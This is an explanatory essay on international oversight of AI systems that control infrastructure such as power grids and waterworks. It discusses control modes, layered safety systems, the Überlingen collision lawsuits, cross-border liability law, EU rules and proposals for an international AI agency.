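# International bodies for overseeing AI systems that run safety-critical infrastructure

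## What it means for AI to run safety-critical infrastructure

Safety-critical infrastructure consists of the physical and digital systems whose failure can kill people or cut off essential services, such as electricity grids, air traffic control, nuclear plants and waterworks. The organisations that run these systems have relied on automatic control for decades. Some now add artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Governments regulate such equipment at home, and international organisations set rules for parts of it, such as aircraft and ships. But no single international body is responsible for preventing, investigating or paying for the harm when an AI system in this infrastructure fails and the damage crosses a border. Whether the world needs one, and what it would do, depends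 first on what the AI does in the plant or control room, which in 2026 is usually less than the word "run" implies.

Any such system has a developer, which builds the AI model or control software, and an operator, which runs the infrastructure where it is used. It is easier to assign responsibility for a fault when one organisation fills both roles than when the developer and operator are companies in different countries.

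### Advice, supervised action and closed-loop control

An advisory system recommends an action, and a human operator decides whether to take it. In supervised action, the AI system carries out the action itself while an operator monitors the results and can step in. Under closed-loop control, the system repeatedly measures, decides and acts without human approval of each step.

AI in safety-critical infrastructure most commonly advises human operators, as in the following three power-grid systems, none of which can act on the grid alone. TenneT, which operates transmission grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, for example by reconfiguring connections in the network. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* reports that such tools remain in "assistance mode", in which context and recommendations flow only to the operator,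 who decides. GridCompanion, an assistant that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, has an even more limited role. It helps control-room staff with their analyses and does not intervene in grid operations, according to the engineering association VDE (2026). *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot by California's grid operator, California ISO, that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to speed up the checking of requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance.

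In 2025, Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, automated a tool that had previously only advised its operators. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, so when forecasts prove wrong, Swissgrid activates "control energy" at short notice to close the gap. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company article from February 2026, the tool grew out of several master's theses and entered the control room as decision support. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took up so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it turned the recommendations into automatic orders. The "Optimizer Autopilot" now predicts the coming imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, and operators regularly check the results. By the company's own account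 in its annual report, the tool has saved tens of millions of francs. A regulator that had classified the tool as advisory in December 2024 would have needed to reclassify it by June 2025.

The clearest documented closed loop is in drinking water. K-water, South Korea's state water company, treats raw water in eight processes, from intake to ozone. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight. Every one to five minutes, the software reads the sensors, predicts what the process needs, and sets valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, calculates a dose with a model fitted to past data, injects it, and corrects the dose from later readings. Operators used to set the dose with laboratory tests and reference tables,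 and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. Shin puts the number of plants at 43.

The figure of 43 plants needs some qualification. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a system that switches pumps on and off by itself, but its energy module mainly "suggests" operating plans and its maintenance module suggests causes of faults. The AI therefore controls some equipment directly and advises staff on other work. When a delegation visited the pilot plant at Hwaseong, Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded 25 employees, working in teams of four on two shifts. K-water (2025) plans to expand unmanned operation step by step. The 43 plants are also all K-water's own, and city waterworks are at an earlier stage. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced the country's first AI purification plant for a local waterworks only in April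 2026.

The boundary between supervised action and closed-loop control is not sharp. Nobody approves each purchase that the Swiss autopilot makes, so on a strict reading it is already a closed loop for one narrow task, though an operator watches it closely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cyber security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies, draws a single line between "passive" AI, whose recommendations pass through an operator, and "active" AI, which directly influences control. It urges caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. On that view, the step from advising to acting matters more than how closely somebody watches afterwards.

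Switzerland and Korea are also far from typical. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises the papers on grid operation that CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, collected for its August 2026 session. In the papers on control-room support, most of the AI forecasts demand and congestion, diagnoses faults or helps staff search through alarms. One exception is a voltage controller in Japan's Nagano region. In operation, it kept voltages within their target ranges with significantly fewer switching operations. Oliveira and colleagues write that the AI "recommends" settings, which leaves open whether a person approves them. Britain's system operator, NESO, looked at software that chooses how to configure a grid and found only "a handful" of transmission operators in the early stages of implementing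 machine learning.

The nuclear industry is more cautious still. Plants use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance, but this is separate from the controls. In September 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* described gaps that the industry still had to close before most other uses of AI could move from research to operation. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a joint exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers from several countries worked through a hypothetical case of AI that spots anomalies in live plant data.

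### The older equipment around the AI

An AI controller in a plant is one layer among several. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes these layers for a nuclear plant, and the scheme fits most industrial sites. The innermost layer is ordinary process control, such as a device that measures the level in a tank and adjusts a valve to hold it steady. A trained model can replace that device. Bye cites a case from the chemical industry in which a trained model did, without trouble, a job that the classic type of controller could not do.

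A separate safety loop surrounds this inner loop and shuts the plant down when something goes wrong, whatever the controller commands. Its counterpart on a grid is the protection relay, which opens a circuit breaker when current or voltage leaves its permitted range. Interlocks also protect the system by blocking dangerous combinations of actions, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. Relays and interlocks act on measured quantities, so they work regardless of why the AI chose an action. The outermost layer is the human operator, who can override the automation and take over by hand.

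Bye argues that this arrangement lets an operator use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. The argument follows the three questions with which the US nuclear regulator defines risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. If engineers confine the model to a few known inputs and outputs, they can test it for that specific use, which deals with the first two questions. Backup safety systems deal with the third. The safety claim, in Bye's words, "may rest upon the traditional systems, not the AI". In the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the engineers could then assume that the AI produces the worst output its connections permit and show that the shutdown system can handle it.

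Engineers have good reason to prefer this route, because resting the claim on the AI would require them to prove its reliability directly, which is very hard. Bye notes that AI developers may speak of correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control demands failure rates thousands of times lower than 6%. He distinguishes conventional machine-learning models, which can, within limits, be shown to give the same output for the same input, much like other software, from language models, which can invent an answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The regulators and engineers in the RegLab exercise came to a similar view. They wanted AI whose outputs could be explained, but judged explanations insufficient where the safety stakes are high, and kept defence in depth, the practice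 of placing several barriers between a fault and a disaster, as the foundation.

In practice, this layering consists of specific design choices. The nine agencies want operators to set thresholds at which a plant drops back from AI to conventional automation or manual control. They also prefer data to flow out of the control network to the AI, without a permanent connection back in. In a Korean trial, seven AI models predicted the coagulant dose every hour, and a simulated copy of the waterworks tested each prediction before it was applied to the real plant. Over twelve weeks the plant used 6.88% less coagulant while the water stayed clear, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, which relies on the institute that developed the system.

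The argument from older equipment has limits, though. A relay acts on a fixed threshold, so a chlorine dose that is wrong but inside the permitted range, or an hour of badly chosen power purchases, would not trip anything. Confining AI can also fail to contain its errors. Bye gives the example of maintenance software that never touches the controls but leaves a hidden weakness in the plant, which surfaces later during operation. The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring. He still thinks humans must stay in the loop, because some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, and that designers have to plan the human role from the first day.

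An overseer who examined only the AI model would learn little about how safe the plant is, because much of that safety depends on the wiring around the model.

### How a domestic system becomes an international matter

Most of these systems serve one country under one country's law. They become an international matter by one of three routes.

The first route is a shared physical network. Connected neighbouring grids run at the same frequency, and power flows across borders along whatever lines are available, so one operator's mistake changes the load on another's equipment. Steiner lists exceptional flows in the international grid among the causes of imbalance in Switzerland, so the autopilot already responds to events abroad. Two incidents in the Western Balkans, in 2023 and 2024, show how an error could spread. Oliveira and colleagues summarise a paper that traces structural and procedural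 weaknesses in operational planning and regional coordination. The operators' remedies included coordinated security analysis, better outage planning and daily teleconferences. The summary attributes neither incident to AI, but it suggests that neighbours can do a good deal among themselves to stop errors spreading by this route.

The second route is shared software. Two countries with no cable or pipe between them can run the same control program, so a single flaw or faulty update may appear in both at once. K-water wants its treatment system to become the basis of an ISO standard by 2027, and Shin counts ISO's 173 members as potential export markets. The trade is still small. Shin lists two overseas projects, in Indonesia's new capital and in Long An in Vietnam, and the item for AI dosing and video monitoring comes to $0.29 million. Manufacturers of industrial equipment also increasingly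 build AI into the devices they sell, and this less visible trade may already be larger. The nine agencies advise buyers to demand details of that AI by contract.

The third route is through a global commons, which no state owns, such as the high seas or the atmosphere. If an AI system steered solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, it would affect countries that had neither bought the software nor connected a cable. Unlike the other two routes, this one is still hypothetical.

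### The bodies that exist

The international organisations closest to the subject are intergovernmental. An intergovernmental body is an organisation of states that binds its members only as far as they have agreed by treaty. Four of them are sector agencies, each responsible for one field:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes common standards for international civil aviation, which its member states carry into national law.
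- The International Maritime Organization (IMO) makes the rules on ship safety and on pollution from ships, including the MASS Code for autonomous vessels.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons.
- The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates the observations that national weather services make and the data they exchange.

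An international body can offer guidance without imposing it, as the IAEA does in its report on AI in nuclear plants. According to an editorial note, the report's recommendations represent experts' opinions and are not based on a consensus of all member states. The agency's safety standards carry more weight as a global reference, but national regulators still license reactors.

A supranational body can take decisions that bind states or companies without each state's consent to each decision. The European Union is the main example. Once the Council of member governments and the European Parliament have adopted a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, including, on many subjects, states whose governments voted against it. The European Commission can also fine a company for breaking competition law. None of the four sector agencies can do that. The EU's members consented to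 these powers once, by treaty, for a whole class of future decisions. Much of the argument over an international body for AI is about whether states would do the same for equipment as sensitive as their power grids.

### Frontier models and deployed systems

Since 2023 governments have also set up institutions specifically for AI, but these mostly oversee frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These institutions assess what a model could do in anybody's hands, often before release, and put their questions chiefly to its developer. Overseeing a deployed system means checking what one piece of software does in one plant over many months, with that plant's sensors and staff, and the operator has most of the answers. Few systems fall into both groups. No test for frontier capability would identify the K-water models that dose drinking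 water, for example, because they are of old, simple types such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) examines the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries created to study the risks of advanced models. The institutes' international network has eleven members, with average budgets of about $10 million and staffs of a few dozen. Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that the institutes exist to monitor frontier models for dangers such as biological and cyber capabilities and loss of control. They also find that the institutes' mandates do not include monitoring systems after deployment, measuring effects on the people a system serves, or ensuring accountability for harm that has already occurred.

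The finding comes from a working draft published by a foundation whose business is auditing deployed systems, so the foundation has an interest in the gap the draft describes. The draft also generalises about eleven bodies with different legal bases. Its cases are mainly public services such as child welfare and health care, and none is a power grid. Still, the finding fits the institutes' size, since a few dozen people could not keep track of the control software of one national grid, let alone every country's. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath the institutes, while in much of the Global South the institutes and similar new bodies are the only layer. For infrastructure, the other layers in richer countries include nuclear regulators and aviation authorities, whose powers generally end at the border.

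The separation between the two kinds of oversight may not last. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) reports that K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI, a developer of frontier models, in October 2025. It covers language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation. If a frontier model is used in a waterworks, an institute may have tested before release whether it helps with weapons or cyber attacks, but somebody else would have to check whether it doses chlorine correctly in a plant in Long An.

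## Who is responsible when harm crosses a border

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can make a person, company or state explain it, correct it or pay for it. When AI runs infrastructure that serves more than one country, there are usually several possible defendants. Several companies and at least two governments are typically involved in the system, and each can blame another. A hypothetical accident shows how a claim can fail in court against all of them.

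### A blackout in three countries

A company in country A develops an AI controller for electricity grids. An engineering firm, the integrator, connects it to the grid of country B, and B's regulator approves the installation. The grid operator in B runs it in closed-loop control. The controller misreads a rare pattern of demand and sends too much power down the lines towards country C. Protection relays in C disconnect the overloaded lines, as they should, and the rest of C's grid collapses. A patient dies when a home ventilator stops, and a factory loses two days of production.

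The patient's family could start with the developer. In most countries they would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the blackout. C's courts may well accept the case because the harm occurred there, but a judgment is of little use unless the developer has assets in C or a court in A will enforce it. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) calls this the jurisdictional side of the gap, in which companies avoid compliance by having no legal presence in some countries. Venturini and Meira are campaigners writing about AI in general, but their point applies readily to exported control software. The claim can also fail on the facts, because the developer will say that the controller worked as specified and that the fault lay in B's sensors or in retraining on B's data. The records that could settle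 this are in a control room in B and on servers in A. The factory has a further problem, because many legal systems do not compensate purely financial loss unless a contract provides for it.

The integrator decided which equipment the AI could command and when the grid would drop back to conventional control, so its mistakes may matter more than the model's. The family would have to show that these choices fell below professional standards. It would probably have to do so in a court in B, using design documents that only the integrator and the operator hold. If the operator wrote the specification and the integrator followed it, the family's claim would probably fail. The operator could sue the integrator for breach of contract, but the family could not, because it has no contract with either.

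The operator is the most obvious defendant, since it was running the system. Under ordinary negligence law, the family must show that a careful operator would have acted differently, for instance by switching the controller off in time. The operator will answer that it bought an approved product, followed the manual and had only seconds to notice the error. In many countries, statutes or contracts also limit what a grid company owes for interrupted supply.

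The family would normally have to sue B's regulator in B's courts, because state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another state's official acts, usually bars the claim in C. They would need to prove that the regulator approved the controller carelessly and owed a duty to people abroad. Legislatures often protect regulators from suits over good-faith decisions.

Finally, C's government could take up the family's case against B itself. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. C would have to prove that B took too little care over a risk it knew or should have known about. A claim against A would be weaker still, because the dangerous activity took place in B. All of these defendants could have a good defence, which would leave the family with nothing.

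### The collision over Überlingen

A real aviation accident had many of the same features. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Their warning system was automation rather than AI, since it followed fixed rules that engineers had written. But one crew received opposite instructions from the warning system and a human, and a company from one country was controlling the airspace of another.

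The warning system, TCAS, detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. The units on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, sets out what happened. At 21:34:42 UTC, both units warned their crews of traffic. Seven seconds later the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late to restore the required separation, began instructing the Russian crew to descend. At 21:34:56, as the Russian crew pushed the nose down, TCAS issued "climb" to them and "descend" to the cargo crew. The Russian copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller.

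The controller then repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on the left. The cargo crew followed TCAS and descended as well. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the conflicting advice.

BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to follow him against TCAS. It also identified underlying causes. ICAO's rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled this part of German airspace, had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. German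 law barred BFU from assigning blame or liability. Accident investigators value this separation because it encourages witnesses to speak. The courts had to decide blame and liability instead, and they gave quite different answers.

In September 2007 a Swiss criminal court convicted three Skyguide managers and the leader of a maintenance project and acquitted four other employees, as SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) reports. All the sentences were suspended. Skyguide had already paid victims' families in out-of-court settlements in 2003 and 2004. The controller who gave the instructions never stood trial, because a man who had lost family members in the crash killed him in February 2004.

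In July 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable for the collision, in a €2.6 million suit brought by Bashkirian Airlines, which had operated the passenger jet. The court reasoned that Germany had never effectively transferred the "sovereign task of securing air space" to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). German authorities had argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable, according to AviationPros' *Germany to pay damages to Russian airline for 2002 collision*, but the court held that Germany could not pass the liability on to Skyguide, as Business Recorder reported. The court did not set the amount of damages. An appeal was still waiting for a hearing in September 2008, according to Expatica (2008), so the ruling is a first-instance decision and not settled law. The court also rejected an attempt by Skyguide's insurer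 to put part of the blame on the Russian pilot. It said any error of his was "completely insignificant", although BFU had listed the crew's decision among the immediate causes.

The legal basis for Skyguide's work remained in dispute for years. The state of Baden-Württemberg, where the aircraft came down, complained in the Bundesrat (2009), parliament's upper house, that no treaty had assigned Skyguide this work and that Skyguide was not subject to German law. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 87d)* (Bundestag, 2009), proposed a constitutional amendment to let foreign organisations control air traffic over Germany. According to the Bundestag's *Änderungen des Grundgesetzes seit 1949*, the amendment took effect on 1 August 2009, seven years after the collision.

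The Konstanz ruling rested on the German constitution, under which air traffic control was a sovereign task, so it should not be read as a general rule that states are liable for outsourced infrastructure. In many countries a company runs the grid under licence, and a court might well hold the company, not the state, responsible for its failures. The ruling is more useful as a warning to governments that let a foreign company or its software perform a public function before settling who is liable.

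The longest dispute concerned the makers of TCAS. Relatives of 30 victims sued two American companies, Honeywell and ACSS, in the United States, but US courts declined the case because they considered another country more suitable. The case moved to Spain, the flight's destination. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) describes the first two judgments. The trial court awarded about $10.5 million in 2010 because it found that the pilots' guide did not make clear that TCAS takes priority over a controller. Two years later, the appeal court held the makers solely liable and raised the total to $66.5 million.

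In January 2015, twelve and a half years after the collision, Spain's supreme court revised the outcome again. *Sentencia 649/2014* (Tribunal Supremo, 2015) left the makers liable for manufacturing defects and inadequate information, but not for the design. TCAS should have reversed its advice once the Russian crew disobeyed it, and it did not. Engineers had been studying an improvement since 2000, but the US aviation regulator, the FAA, set the software's specification and did not approve an improved version until April 2009. The makers could not lawfully sell it before then.

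The court halved what ACSS owed to account for Skyguide's share of the fault, because the law of Arizona, where ACSS was based, divides liability among everyone who contributed to the harm, even those who are not in court. Honeywell got no reduction because it came under New Jersey law, which makes no deduction for absent parties.

The makers' defence about design succeeded because the FAA had laid down the algorithms themselves. The Tribunal Supremo defined that defence narrowly, and meeting a regulator's minimum safety requirements would not have been enough. An AI developer would probably be unable to use it, because no regulator is likely to prescribe the millions of learned values in a neural network.

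### Why responsibility is hard to place

Two years after Überlingen, Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would make such disputes impossible to settle fairly. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for harm the machine causes while behaving as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.

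This arrangement fails when a machine learns during use, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach the best possible, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. The problem is worse for neural networks, because nobody can read off what they have stored, and for systems that learn by trial and error, because they have to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

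Matthias's case is strongest for systems that keep learning in operation. Engineers can test a model much like other equipment if they freeze it before installation and confine it as Bye recommends. Somebody also decides to let a controller learn on a live grid, knowing that the controller will sometimes be wrong. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such a product without advertising its dangers. The Spanish courts held the makers of TCAS liable on roughly that ground.

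Responsibility can also be hard to assign when no machine learning is involved. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and each contribution may be too small or too innocent to justify blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly states that the more complex a computing system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible when it fails. At Überlingen, the people who contributed included the lone controller, his resting colleague, the managers who tolerated the practice, the technicians who had taken a warning program and a telephone line out of service, and the people who drafted ICAO's rules. An AI controller would add a developer, an integrator and whoever supplied the training data.

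When people do settle on someone to blame, they may pick the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the human protects the technology's reputation. Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers and officials blamed human error. Elish argues that the control room's designers, and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, had at least as much control over what happened as the operators but received less of the blame. She does not claim that the operators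 did nothing wrong.

The Swiss convictions of managers and a project leader, rather than the controllers, show that courts can resist the tendency to blame operators. But the risk remains, particularly with advisory systems. An operator who formally approves every recommendation looks responsible for all of them, even if she has thirty seconds for each and cannot check the calculation behind it.

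The usual reply to Matthias is that society can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, and can require someone to pay for harm without blaming them for it. Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes, even though they can't control everything those employees do. Under strict liability, those who carry out dangerous activities must pay for the harm they cause, even without proof of fault. A licence or contract can name who compensates victims, who keeps the records and who has the authority to switch the system off.

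I think the reply largely succeeds as far as payment is concerned.

It does less to ensure explanation and correction, because a company can pay a claim without finding out what its software did. It also depends on a legislature or a contract that binds everyone involved. B's parliament can make B's grid operator liable, but it has no direct power over a developer in A and cannot give C's courts the means to collect. Both of those require agreement between states.

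### What one state owes another

The law on cross-border harm began with a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. In 1938 an arbitral tribunal awarded the United States $78,000, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada was therefore held responsible for damage that a private company caused. But Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide, and experts could trace the smoke to one chimney far more easily than they could trace a blackout to one line of software.

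Later courts developed this principle into a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take the measures reasonably expected of it to prevent significant harm to its neighbours. A state that takes those measures has met the duty even if harm still occurs. When Argentina complained to the ICJ about a pulp mill on Uruguay's side of a shared river, the court found in 2010 that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

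The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad through their physical consequences, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. Operating a grid controller that can overload a neighbouring state's lines probably qualifies, because electricity physically crosses the border. It is less clear that the articles cover A, which exported only code.

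If B did all of this and C still lost its power, B would have met its duty and would owe C nothing under these articles. A state that owes due diligence pays only if it failed to take proper care, not simply because a loss happened. The commission confirms in its commentary that the duty does not guarantee the total prevention of harm. For AI, nobody has yet agreed what proper care looks like. An international body that wrote down the expected tests and safeguards would make a breach much easier to prove, even if it had no power to punish anyone.

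The commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss cover the remaining losses. Under them, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance and see that further money is available if the insurance runs out. The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. In the imaginary blackout, the operator would be B's grid company, though a developer running the controller remotely might also fit the definition. The principles would solve much of the family's problem if they were law, but they are recommendations, and states have not turned either text into a treaty.

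Older treaties can also fit autonomous machines badly. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as a human act, so pollution that an autonomous ship caused by itself might not count. The worry seems somewhat overstated, because the convention covers substances that people introduce "directly or indirectly", and somebody sends the ship to sea. The IMO's MASS Code also keeps a human master responsible. A defendant's lawyers could still use the ambiguity.

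### Three treaty models

For a few dangerous activities, states have gone further than due diligence and decided in advance who pays.

| | Nuclear accidents | Damage from space objects | Oil spills from tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant's operator alone | The launching state, or several jointly | The ship's registered owner |
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Not needed for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | Not needed, with few exceptions |
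| Ceiling | Usually, with compulsory insurance | None | Depends on the ship's size, with compulsory insurance for larger cargoes |
| Where the claim goes | Normally the courts of the country where the accident happened | From government to government, then to a claims commission | Courts of the country that suffered the damage |
| Recovery from the maker | Only if a contract allows it, or from a person who intended the damage | Left to other law | Allowed |

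The nuclear treaties, which date from the 1960s, channel all liability to the operator of a plant and protect the companies that designed and supplied it. Victims do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part, and insurers can concentrate their cover on one policy. Suppliers wanted this protection before they would sell reactors abroad. But the treaties bind only the states that join them. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries no compensation.

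The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes governments liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, without proof of fault. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, part of the cost of the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability. Even under this rule, and with no doubt about whose satellite it was, Canada waited three years and received half of what it claimed.

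Under the current oil spill convention, which dates from 1992, the shipowner pays up to a limit, and victims can sue the insurer directly. The convention shields the crew, pilots, charterers and salvors from most claims, but not the shipbuilder, and the owner can try to recover its payments from others. Separate funds cover part of what exceeds the owner's limit.

The nuclear model would be the simplest for victims of an AI failure, but it assumes that the operator controls most of the risk. That is plausible in a nuclear plant, where the operator trains the staff, maintains the equipment and can shut down the reactor. It is much less plausible if a developer retrains a controller and sends updates to dozens of grids, while each grid's operator can do little except switch the controller off. Protecting the developer from all claims would then remove a good incentive to be careful. Operators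 could try to restore that incentive through contracts, but a small waterworks has little bargaining power against a large software company.

The space model could make the developer's home state liable, since several launching states can be jointly liable and a victim state can demand the full sum from any of them. By analogy, A and B would both be liable for the blackout. But the patient's family would depend on C's government to pursue the claim, and A is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for all the control software its companies export.

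The oil-spill liability model fits best, with some changes. The grid operator would pay victims across the border without proof of fault, up to an insured limit, and could then recover money from the AI developer according to how much of the risk the developer controlled. The treaty would have to stop developers from excluding that recovery in their contracts. A developer that can change the software after delivery could be jointly liable from the start. One faulty update could still black out many grids on the same day and exhaust several operators' insurance at once, a problem that tanker insurers do not face.

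### The position in the European Union

No treaty of this kind exists for AI. The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules, but it covers preventing harm and compensating for it in separate laws that apply from different dates.

The AI Act of 2024 covers prevention. It treats as high-risk any AI system that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must manage risks, document the design, enable logging and make human oversight possible. Operators must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property. A controller that can overload a power line would probably qualify, while a tool that only buys balancing power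 cheaply might not.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

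The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Negligence claims against an operator therefore still depend on the national law that applies.

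The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer.

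The directive also addresses part of Matthias's argument. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a manufacturer that still controls the software through updates remains liable for defects those updates introduce. But a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. A developer whose controller failed in a way nobody could have foreseen would try to use this defence.

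If the blackout happened inside the EU and the controller entered the market after 9 December 2026, the patient's family could sue the developer under the directive. The factory could not, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial loss.

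## Proposals for an international agency and what each would oversee

Outside the European Union, the patient's family could not rely on such a directive, and no international body would investigate the blackout. Scholars, companies and governments have proposed dozens of international bodies for AI since 2018, when France and Canada planned an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Most of the detailed proposals focus on how companies build frontier models and would give an agency little or no role in overseeing an AI controller in a control room.

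The proposals differ in what the body would oversee, what it could order or forbid, which states would join, and whether it would cover AI in infrastructure.

### The academic designs

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models according to what the body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus and norms, coordinate regulation, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute the benefits of AI. A body that oversaw AI in power grids would need, at least, to coordinate regulation, enforce standards and respond to emergencies. The review leaves open whether one organisation should combine several functions, as the IAEA does.

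The count of 49 covers only new institutions. States could also rely on the reach of their own laws abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt organisations such as ICAO, the IMO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Adapting existing organisations deals most directly with infrastructure, but the review mentions it only in passing, though it cautions that states have lately tended to extend old institutions instead of founding new ones.

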